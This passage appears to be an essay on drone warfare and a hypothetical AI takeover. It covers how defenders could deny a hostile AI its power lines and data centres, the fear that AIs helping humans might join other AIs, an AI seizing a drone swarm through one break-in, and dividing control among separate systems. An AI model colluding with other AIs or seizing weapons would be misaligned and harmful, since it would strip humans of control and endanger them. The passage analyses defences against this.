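But humans would have automated weapons too. Scharre points out that drones help defenders, as in Ukraine, by exposing attackers as they gather. Drones also help the weaker side. Ukraine neutralised much of Russia's Black Sea fleet with drone boats, destroying ships worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a cost of a few tens of millions.

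Drones are much better at denying ground than at holding it. This could matter a great deal against an AI, which would have to hold some ground because its computers, power stations and factories stand in particular places and depend on power lines, roads and deliveries. Human defenders would only need to deny it those places. Karnofsky expects AIs to hide their headquarters, spread them out or arm them well enough to deter an attack. That might protect a data centre, but guarding hundreds of kilometres of power line is much harder.

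Defenders keep this advantage only while they control their own weapons. Karnofsky is most worried by the case where the AIs helping humans join the other AIs. The automation that saves defenders the most labour may also be the most valuable for an AI to seize. Fibre-optic drones would be hard to hijack remotely, but each one needs a crew. A swarm that one officer can command needs far fewer people, but an AI might seize the whole swarm with a single break-in.

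Governments can reduce this risk by dividing control. Rulers afraid of coups have long split their armed forces among rival organisations so that no single one can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the same approach works for computer systems only if no one group can disable every way of recovering control. Running an army's drones on several separate systems, with different software and different people able to shut each one down, would come closer to meeting this condition. It would also save less labour, because each system would need its own operators, engineers and mechanics.
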